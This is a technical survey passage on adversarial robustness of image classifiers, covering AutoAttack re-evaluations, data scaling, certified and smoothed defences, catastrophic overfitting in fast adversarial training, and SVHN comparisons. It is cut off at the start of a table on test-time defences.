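Three well-known networks lost almost the same amount of robust accuracy when Croce and Hein retested them. One of them, from Carmon and colleagues, had also trained on extra unlabelled images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
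| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |

All three published scores were about three points too high, so the comparisons between them held up. TRADES led the Mądry network by 9.4 points before the retest and 9.0 after it. The lead of the Carmon network was 15.5 points both times. (The TRADES figures are for a budget of 0.031, very slightly below 8/255.)

Leads of a point or less were much less reliable. One network, trained with local linearisation, had a published score of 52.81%, just below the 53.29% published for a network from a public robustness library. Under AutoAttack, they scored 52.84% and 49.25%. The first network had looked slightly worse because its designers had attacked it far harder than usual. A network from a study of overfitting had a published score of 58%, ahead of one at 57.4% that used pre-training on other images, but it was 1.5 points behind under AutoAttack.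 A reader comparing two published scores therefore needs to know how hard each team attacked its own network.

### Variants that lost 23 to 40 points

Five other networks in the same study were also trained with variants of adversarial training, but they lost most of their reported advantage. The table gives their robust accuracy under three versions of Auto-PGD and under the full AutoAttack. Both bilateral networks are from Wang and Zhang, and feature scattering is from Zhang and Wang.

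| Training method | Published | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral training, first network | 58.6% | 59.09% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
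| Bilateral training, second network | 66.9% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |

The cross-entropy attack roughly reproduced the published scores, and in four cases it did slightly worse than the designers' own attacks. A better optimiser therefore made no difference while the loss stayed the same. Switching to the DLR loss lowered accuracy by 8 to 33 points, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it by another 7 to 12 points. On many images, the untargeted attack had evidently moved towards a class it couldn't reach within the perturbation budget, even though another class was reachable.

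The training methods are a likely explanation. Feature scattering creates its training images by displacing the network's internal features, whereas ordinary adversarial training creates them by raising the loss on the correct label. Bilateral training changes the labels as well as the images. Neither method closely approximates the inner maximum in the formula above, so training can finish with a low loss on the images it generated and a high loss elsewhere in the permitted range. Croce and Hein's results show which attacks fail on the finished networks, but not which step in training caused the failure. A controlled test would have to change one part of each method at a time.

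The five networks' clean accuracy, between 89.98% and 92.82%, also suggested that their reported robustness gains might not hold up. Adversarial training without extra data usually lowers clean accuracy, and the Mądry network's is 87.14%. An apparent improvement in both clean accuracy and robustness may be real, or it may result from training against a weaker attack. The five networks are far more robust than an undefended one, whose accuracy under attack is zero, but less robust than the Mądry network they were supposed to improve on.

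A new loss can also fail to add anything to adversarial training. The Max-Mahalanobis loss gave no robustness by itself, but combined with adversarial training it had a published robust accuracy of 55.0%. AutoAttack reduced this to 43.48%, about the same as the Mądry network's, although the Max-Mahalanobis network was smaller.

### More images and larger networks

The gains that survived after 2019 came mainly from data. The next table shows some of them, using the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench records for each network. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

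| Year | Training data | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 only, TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
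| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

The rows differ in several ways, but RobustBench also lists networks from the same paper that differ in fewer. In the 2020 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them. Network size mattered much less without the extra images. Moving from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 added only 0.3 points without them, while moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 added 3.1 points with them.

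By 2021, researchers could get similar results without collecting more photographs. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10's training set and used it to make new labelled examples. The most successful generators have been diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data.

The quality of the generator seems to matter more than the number of images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 100 million synthetic images in 2021 scored 63.38%, and one trained on 20 million from a better diffusion model in 2023 scored 67.31%. The training recipes also differed, so the images may not account for the full four-point gain.

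Recent changes to the network design or the loss have brought smaller gains. A modified WideResNet reached 71.07% in 2023, 0.38 points above the standard design trained on the same number of synthetic images. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) derived a family of smooth losses for adversarial training and reports that they beat a strong version of TRADES in both clean and robust accuracy in every setting tested. He averaged the results over three training runs, which makes it less likely that a gain of a few tenths of a point is due to random variation between runs.

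### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much more robustness larger networks and datasets could provide. They used TRADES with ten PGD steps to train eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images by changing the diffusion model or the number of steps it took to generate each image. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of synthetic and real images, where lower is better. The FID of their datasets ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

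For a given image quality, they fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, while E remains however large both become. In the full version, B and E also depend on image quality. Poor images therefore make extra data less useful and raise the final loss. (*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws on this result when it says that low-quality synthetic data limits the benefit of scaling.)

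Image quality also affects how best to divide computation between a larger network and more images. With the worst images, the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of training computation and the best dataset size as the 0.27 power. With good images, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43. Ten times the computation is therefore best used on a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images when the images are poor, and on a network 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images when they are good.

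These fits implied that the previous record holder, a network with 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights using the same amount of computation, and it reached 71.59%. They then used more computation to train the WideResNet-94-16 that scored 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another of their networks trained only on synthetic images and still reached 71.7%.

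The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited size. Reaching human performance, which the team also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their best network. The team estimated that 25,000 of the fastest chips then available would need about 3,000 years to do this.

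The prediction for the 79-million-weight network, which came true, was close to the data used for the fit. The 90% plateau is extrapolated much further, across several powers of ten in computation, and it assumes WideResNets trained in one way. A better training method could change the fitted constants. The compute estimate is therefore good evidence that scaling the present method won't solve the problem, but it is of little use for judging methods that nobody has tried.

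### Images whose true class has changed

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust accuracy might stop at 90% because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 each classified the attacked versions of these images. The three people also rated their confidence as high or low, and later classified the unaltered versions.

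On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was around 25% lower than on the unaltered ones. If the people and GPT-4 were each right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, overall accuracy would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. Some showed nothing recognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, because the attack had turned the image into a recognisable picture of something else. One image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to the people.

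Invalid images are a problem for the benchmark because a network that classifies them as people do loses points. But they explain only part of the remaining error. The network misclassified 632 images before any attack, and the attack caused 1,997 more errors. Even if all 727 invalid images were among those 1,997, at least 1,270 of the new errors were on images people could still recognise.

Bartoldson and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the invalid images. The network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. The adjustment slightly overstates the network's accuracy because the team looked for invalid images only among those the network had misclassified, so every image they removed was one of its errors.

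The predicted plateau closely matches the human score, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the people saw images designed to fool one particular network. A different network would have produced different images and perhaps a different human score. Bartoldson and colleagues also note that the results don't indicate how people would do against attacks designed to fool humans. The 90% human score comes from only three people, all from the research team, so it is best read as a rough sign that perfect accuracy at 8/255 is the wrong target.

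### Have any of the leaders been overrated?

The network ranked second on RobustBench once appeared to hold the record. It comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a new operation to adversarially trained networks. The paper reported that this raised the Bartoldson network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

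MeanSparse modifies the values entering each activation function in a network. For each channel, it computes the mean and standard deviation σ over the training images. It then replaces any value within α·σ of the mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged. For example, if a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α = 0.25, values of 0.45 and 0.58 both become 0.5, while 0.63 stays the same. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them.

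The operation also has a derivative of zero throughout that range and a jump at either end, much like the rounding step in a defence with shattered gradients. Because the zero derivative would have interfered with training, Amini and colleagues added the operation afterwards. They chose α by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest measured robustness and little loss of clean accuracy. If the robustness measurement relies on gradients, this procedure may select a value that blocks the attack over one that makes the network more robust.

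An attack with BPDA lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with an earlier network that RobustBench lists, and with a 2021 defence that added a neural ODE block, which processes an image by solving a differential equation. The next table compares these defences with ordinary adversarially trained networks.

| Network | AutoAttack | After further attacks | Underlying network |
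|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with extra images (2021) | 66.58% | 66.56% | – |
| PreActResNet-18 with synthetic images (2021) | 58.63% | 58.50% | – |

In the first three rows, the added component seemed to improve the score by 1 to 5 points, but further attacks removed the whole gain. For the neural ODE defence, the attacker computed adversarial examples on the underlying network and then used them against the defended one. In the last two rows, the further attack targeted many wrong classes in turn and lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. AutoAttack's accuracy estimates were therefore nearly right for the two ordinary networks, but 2 to 7 points too high for the three with an added component.

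The Bartoldson network remains first on RobustBench at 73.71%, and the leaderboard records no lower figure for it. Other researchers may have tried stronger attacks and failed, or they may not have tried, and the leaderboard doesn't show which. The network's ordinary design makes a large error in the figure less likely.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still cites the old MeanSparse score. It studies the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at this budget and names MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%. All 98 networks date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard had no newer record in 2026.

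### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Bunzel also found that these 98 networks average 87.49% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 7.59 points below ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The average gap was about the same, 7.92 points, for the 41 networks compared with one of exactly the same design.

The best networks lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust average 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. Since 2018, clean and robust accuracy have risen together as training sets have grown, so the gain in robust accuracy hasn't come from giving up more clean accuracy.

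MixedNUTS, a defence from 2024, reduces the cost further by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy is 95.19%, and its robust accuracy is 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an attack adapted to the mixture. The adapted attack took off much less than it did from MeanSparse, which suggests that most of the robustness comes from the robust network inside. (It isn't more robust than the best single networks, but it makes fewer mistakes when nobody is attacking.)

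### Certified defences

Certified defences come with a proof of robustness for each image they count, so nobody can lower their scores later with a cleverer attack.

A verifier can construct a proof by following ranges of values through the network. For example, if a unit's first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its second between 0.1 and 0.3, and the unit computes twice the first minus the second, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is higher than the highest possible logit for every other class, the image is certified.

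These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a verifier that tracks each range separately allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, the excess can become so large that the verifier can't certify anything. Certified training therefore adjusts the weights to keep the ranges narrow, which restricts what the network can learn.

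RobustBench includes one network with such a guarantee, a five-layer network from 2020. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the two, so AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the test images. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, slightly higher than the Mądry network's accuracy under attack.

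Certified defences have done much better on handwritten digits. The most robust digit classifier in Croce and Hein's study had 93.32% certified accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, they concluded in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training at large perturbation budgets. The 32.24% result is also from 2020, and RobustBench ranks networks by attack results, so that figure may not be the best certified accuracy available today.

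### Randomised smoothing

The range-tracking method examines every layer, which is hard for large networks. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this combined procedure.

If the most common class has probability p of at least one half under the noise, no ℓ2 change smaller than

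R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can displace it. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9), for example, is 1.28.

The formula is derived from the classifier that is easiest to attack for a given p. Its boundary is a flat surface at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. If the attacker moves the image a distance d straight towards the boundary, the class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), reaching one half at the boundary. For any other classifier with the same p, the attacker must move the image at least as far to change the prediction.

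With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. After an ℓ2 change of 0.2, the class still has a probability of at least 68%. A larger p gives a larger radius.

A radius of 0.32 may sound generous next to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, but shifting every colour value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than five times the radius. The certificate covers a shift of every value only up to about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255. (It also covers some changes that the usual ℓ∞ budget forbids, such as altering a single colour value by 81 levels.)

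Extending the radius to 1.74 is hard. With p = 0.9, the noise would need a standard deviation (σ) of 1.36, which is more than the difference between black and white. With σ = 0.25, p would have to be within about two parts in a trillion of 1. The procedure estimates p by sampling, and even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, that shows only that p is at least 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.95. Confirming a radius of 1.74 at this noise level would take about four trillion copies of each image.

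*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* makes the same two criticisms of smoothing in general. Its certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and it needs a great deal of computation. The paper also says that adversarial training works poorly as networks get larger. The RobustBench results don't support this for CIFAR-10 when there are enough training images, although further gains there are very resource-intensive.

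### How a certificate can mislead

Readers most often misinterpret a correct robustness certificate by applying it to a different distance or budget, for example by treating an ℓ2 certificate of 0.32 as protection against an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. Certified accuracies can be compared directly with each other, or with AutoAttack scores, only if they use the same distance and budget.

A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction will stay the same within the perturbation budget, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a certificate for every image at any budget, but it gets 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set right. Certified accuracy counts only the certified images that the classifier labels correctly, while the share of images with a certificate also includes mislabelled ones.

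A deployed classifier certifies the image it receives, which may not be the original. An attacker who exceeds the perturbation limit can submit an altered image that lies well inside the wrong class. The classifier will then return the wrong label with a large certified radius, and the proof will be valid. A large radius is therefore not evidence that an image is unaltered.

With randomised smoothing, the proof depends on a statistical estimate. If an evaluator accepts a 0.1% chance of error per image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates may be wrong on average. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy voting procedure, so someone who saves time by running the underlying network once, without noise, has no guarantee.

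Finally, a robustness proof doesn't establish that the label still fits the perturbed image. For some of the 727 images in the Bartoldson study, a certificate at 8/255 would require the classifier to keep answering "horse" after the image no longer looked like one.

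## Do the same findings hold on SVHN?

Adversarial training also makes networks more robust on SVHN, but a version that needs less computation and works on CIFAR-10 fails completely on SVHN at the same perturbation budget. For most other defences, the large re-evaluations don't show whether the CIFAR-10 findings hold on SVHN, because the attacks on the nine ICLR defences and the thirteen later ones, and the first AutoAttack study, all left SVHN out. These studies therefore didn't check any SVHN scores the defences had reported, even where they reduced the CIFAR-10 score to zero. RobustBench's ranking of CIFAR-10 networks doesn't answer the question either, because the same training methods may do better or worse on SVHN.

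Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) provide the most direct comparison in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained the same network design on both datasets, with budgets of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. They left out larger SVHN budgets because many of the networks did hardly better than one that always gives the same answer. Such a network scores 18.5% on their SVHN test images, where some digits are more common than others, but only 10% on CIFAR-10. A robust accuracy of 24% is therefore much less impressive on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

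### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step FGSM examples takes much less computation than training on ten-step PGD examples, but it often works for a while and then suddenly fails. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In one CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it happen around the 23rd pass through the training images. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

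An evaluator who used only FGSM would have mistaken this for a huge improvement. Comparing FGSM with PGD wouldn't show the usual sign of masking either, because PGD does more damage than FGSM, as it should. The failure is visible in the PGD score itself.

A short PGD attack can miss catastrophic overfitting, though. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 training batches. Between two saves, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. As the collapse continued, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%.

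### Why one step stops working

FGSM finds the worst change within the budget if the gradient is the same throughout that range. Suppose the loss rises for the first three brightness levels in FGSM's direction but falls below its starting value by the eighth. FGSM jumps all eight levels and ends up with a lower loss than it started with, whereas PGD can stay near the peak. A network with a loss like this does well on its FGSM training examples without being robust.

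Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient's direction varies within the budget:

gradient alignment = average of cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)),

where η is a random change within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradients at the two points have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training images.

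The same pattern appeared in a tiny network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small random changes. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, no particular filters were found to be responsible for the collapse.

Pan's experiments help explain why training doesn't repair the damage. He kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust during the collapse, and moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. Along that line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy fell by about 70%. Moving the weights back would therefore have barely reduced the training loss.

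Other researchers describe the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response. Both accounts may be compatible with the loss of local linearity. The evidence for local linearity goes beyond correlation, because a penalty that keeps the gradients aligned also prevents the collapse.

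### A remedy that fails on SVHN

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. At 8/255, the training attack shifts each colour value by a random amount between −8 and +8, moves it up or down by 10, then limits the total shift to the budget. A shift that starts at −5 and moves up ends at +5, while one that starts at +3 would reach +13 and is cut back to +8.

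Wong and colleagues suggested that this helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea by training with ten-step PGD but forcing every change to be the full +8 or −8. The resulting networks had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety made no difference.

They argue that the random start works because it makes the average change smaller, and the gradient is a better guide over short distances. For a budget ε and step size α, the typical change per colour value is

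√(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3).

With ε = 8 and α = 10, this is about 7.1 brightness levels instead of 8. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness did just as well on CIFAR-10, scoring 45.35% against 45.60% with the random start. (Both figures are for networks saved before any collapse.)

The next table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs. The attack on each network uses the same perturbation budget as its training.

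| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
| Free adversarial training | 45.90% | 0.00% | 43.16% | 18.50% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% | 47.02% | 31.26% |
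| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest perturbation at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, just above the usual budget of 8/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero. On SVHN, the different training methods performed about equally only up to 4/255, and at 8/255 the random start gave no robustness. Testing only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would not have revealed this failure.

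Clean accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The SVHN networks trained with a random start classified 95.38% of unmodified images correctly, more than the 91.92% for networks trained with ten-step PGD.

### Do the other remedies work?

GradAlign, the penalty from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds λ · (1 − gradient alignment) to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on both datasets, but at 8/255 SVHN needed a λ of 2.5, compared with 0.2 for CIFAR-10. They chose λ using the test sets, so the scores may be slightly too high.

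GradAlign was also less effective on SVHN. At 8/255, it came within 2.5 points of ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 but was 10 points behind on SVHN. Two-step PGD scored 5 points higher than GradAlign on SVHN. It was probably also faster, since it needs only one more gradient per batch than FGSM, while GradAlign made FGSM training about three times slower. At 12/255, two-step PGD became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs, and adding GradAlign more than doubled its average score.

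Free adversarial training uses the same gradient computation to update both the image and the weights. On SVHN at 8/255, it averaged 43.16%, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. At 12/255, all five networks predicted the same class for every image.

Another option is to stop training before the collapse, which kept some robustness on both datasets but often left clean accuracy much lower. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a less drastic remedy, which switches to PGD training when a collapse begins and returns to FGSM once the network has recovered.

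Pan's remedy replaces the network's weights with their running average when accuracy falls too far below its best value. It measures accuracy after each pass through the training images, using ten-step PGD on images held out from training. Half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard and none did with it, and the protected networks averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. But the safeguard relies on a modified training loss that keeps the averaged weights robust, and it didn't work with plain FGSM training. Pan tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but not on SVHN, and the failure of the random start is a good reason not to assume it would work there.

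### Multi-step training under stronger attacks

Ten-step PGD training is the most dependable method in the table on both datasets. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2 points higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, although its clean accuracy was 10 points higher. The attack lowered accuracy by 40 points on SVHN and 32 points on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset, so a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

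The 52.08% on SVHN is an upper bound, and it is unclear how much AutoAttack would lower it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give AutoAttack scores only for CIFAR-10, and only for two of the one-step methods:

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start, 8/255 | 45.10% | 42.80% | 2.3 points |
| FGSM with GradAlign, 8/255 | 47.58% | 44.54% | 3.0 points |
| FGSM with GradAlign, 16/255 | 28.88% | 20.56% | 8.3 points |

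The gap for GradAlign nearly tripled when the budget doubled. Since the gap can vary this much on one dataset, subtracting three points from the SVHN score would be a guess. Measuring the SVHN gap requires running both attacks on the same SVHN networks.

### KAN-Robust-Bench

Some new work still tests robustness on SVHN mainly with FGSM and PGD. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) covers three designs of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn their activation functions instead of using fixed ones. Each design was tested on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with ordinary training, adversarial training, randomised smoothing and training on the ranges used for certification.

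Their PGD attacks all use a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The number of steps goes from 10 to 50, and two further versions use 100 steps, one with three restarts and one that averages three gradients per step. The scores for the adversarially trained networks hardly change:

| Network | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps, three restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoolKANNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 54.77% | 54.61% | 54.59% |
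| KANICE, CIFAR-10 | 38.66% | 37.99% | 37.32% |
| KAN-Mixers, SVHN | 69.10% | 68.90% | 68.85% |
| PoolKANNeXt, SVHN | 63.15% | 63.03% | 63.02% |
| KANICE, SVHN | 51.66% | 51.00% | 50.81% |

Meymani and Razavi-Far conclude from the CIFAR-10 scores that the attacks have largely converged, which is reasonable. They also conclude that the results are "meaningful lower-bound estimates" of robustness, which is wrong because a failed attack gives only an upper bound, however long it runs.

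A stable score shows that more steps of the same attack wouldn't lower it much, but it could still be inflated by a misleading gradient or an unsuitable loss. For example, if very large logits have reduced the gradient to zero, the score is exactly the same after 50 steps as after 10. Meymani and Razavi-Far didn't run AutoAttack, which would have tried other losses and an attack that uses no gradients.

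Their results also contain signs that the attacks may be missing adversarial examples. Without any defence, the three designs kept 11.86%, 24.89% and 37.88% accuracy on SVHN under 50-step PGD at 8/255. The undefended network in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study kept about 1% at the same budget, though their attack also had ten restarts. KANs might really be more robust, but researchers should rule out masking before concluding that they are.

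Another sign is that a larger budget helps FGSM so little. On SVHN, the undefended KANICE network scored 65.34% at a budget of 0.01 and still scored 55.94% at 0.09, nearly three times the usual 8/255. FGSM may be overshooting. Running PGD at several budgets would help settle this, but Meymani and Razavi-Far ran it only at 8/255.

The results of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack are harder to explain. Meymani and Razavi-Far list no limit on how far this attack may change an image, and without one it should eventually fool almost any classifier on every image. But the undefended KAN-Mixers network kept 72.09% accuracy on SVHN under this attack, while PGD reduced it to 24.89%. The PGD images are within an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 of the originals. Unless the ℓ2 attack had an unstated limit below 1.74, it missed adversarial examples for at least 47% of the test images.

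### Smoothed networks and their certificates

Meymani and Razavi-Far assume an attacker who knows the defence, but their attack on the smoothed networks uses only the base network's gradients. An adaptive attacker would use EOT to target the defence's output, which is a vote over 64 noisy copies of the image. The smoothed KAN-Mixers network scored 56.28% on SVHN after 10 attack steps and 56.22% after 50, but this stability is little evidence of how it would do against an attack on the full defence.

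The certified scores are also easy to misread. The smoothed PoolKANNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 92.05% on SVHN at 8/255, but only 43.30% accuracy under 50-step ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255. Both results can be true because the certificate covers an ℓ2 distance of 8/255, and the ℓ∞ attack can move an image up to 55 times as far in ℓ2 distance.

The reported average certified radius for this network, 1.10, is too large for 64 noisy copies to support. Even if all 64 get the same label, the lower bound on the class probability is only about 0.90 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.32 at the noise level used. Meymani and Razavi-Far estimate the probability as the share of votes, without a margin for sampling error. The certified accuracy at the much smaller radius of 8/255 is less affected, because it requires a class probability of only about 0.55.

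### Is SVHN easier to defend?

Most of the KANs scored higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and Meymani and Razavi-Far conclude that SVHN is inherently more resilient to attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results don't support this. Their networks trained with ten-step PGD had similar robust accuracy on both datasets, and several methods that take less compute did worse on SVHN.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, provide some further evidence against it. They separate adversarial examples that exploit a quirk of one network from those that change features other networks also use. To tell them apart, they run the original and altered images through four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. If the networks' combined output barely changes, they class the example as exploiting a quirk.

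Attacks on adversarially trained networks needed a budget of about 32/255 to change the shared features substantially on CIFAR-10, but only about 16/255 on SVHN. The networks were a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and a smaller ResNet-18 for SVHN, so the dataset may not account for the whole difference. Crawford and colleagues used one fixed attack, 100-step PGD aimed at a chosen wrong label. This suits their purpose, since they sort only the examples that succeed, but it is a weak basis for a robustness score because an image that resists one wrong label may still be misclassified as another.

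*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a better set of attacks on SVHN. Kernel machines classify an image by its similarity to the training images. Yadav and colleagues test them on several datasets, including SVHN and CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack and SPSA, a black-box attack added to check for gradient masking. They report that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks without adversarial training, but their main comparisons use FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, which are simpler than photographs of street numbers.

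## How have defences that clean or re-process the input at test time fared?

Test-time defences clean each input image, or adjust the network to suit it, before choosing a label. PixelDefend and ME-Net were early examples. Several later defences reported over 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, but most turned out to add little or no robustness to the underlying classifier. Cleaning images with a diffusion model has kept more of its robustness than the other defences, although how much depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

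### Why these defences are hard to test

Suppose a defence cleans an image in 100 steps, each of which runs a neural network and adds fresh noise. To learn how a change to the original image affects the final label, an attacker has to backpropagate through all 100 steps. This requires the values computed at each step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 such steps into 40 GB of memory.

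Randomness in the cleaning process multiplies the computation an attack needs. If the attacker averages each gradient over 20 random runs (EOT) and takes 200 PGD steps, a single image requires 400,000 forward and backward passes through the cleaning network. Evaluators therefore often test only a few hundred images or use an approximate gradient that takes less computation.

Many of these defences solve an optimisation problem for each image, so their gradients can vanish or explode. Attackers usually get round this by using BPDA with the identity function, which computes gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. This approximation gets less accurate the more the defence alters the image.

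### Nine adaptive test-time defences

Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine such defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). Seven alter the image before classifying it, and two alter the network's internal values. The attacker knows everything about the defence except its random numbers. Croce and colleagues also tested each classifier without its defence, because a defence built on an adversarially trained network would score well even if it did nothing.

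| Defence | Time per image, compared with the classifier alone | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
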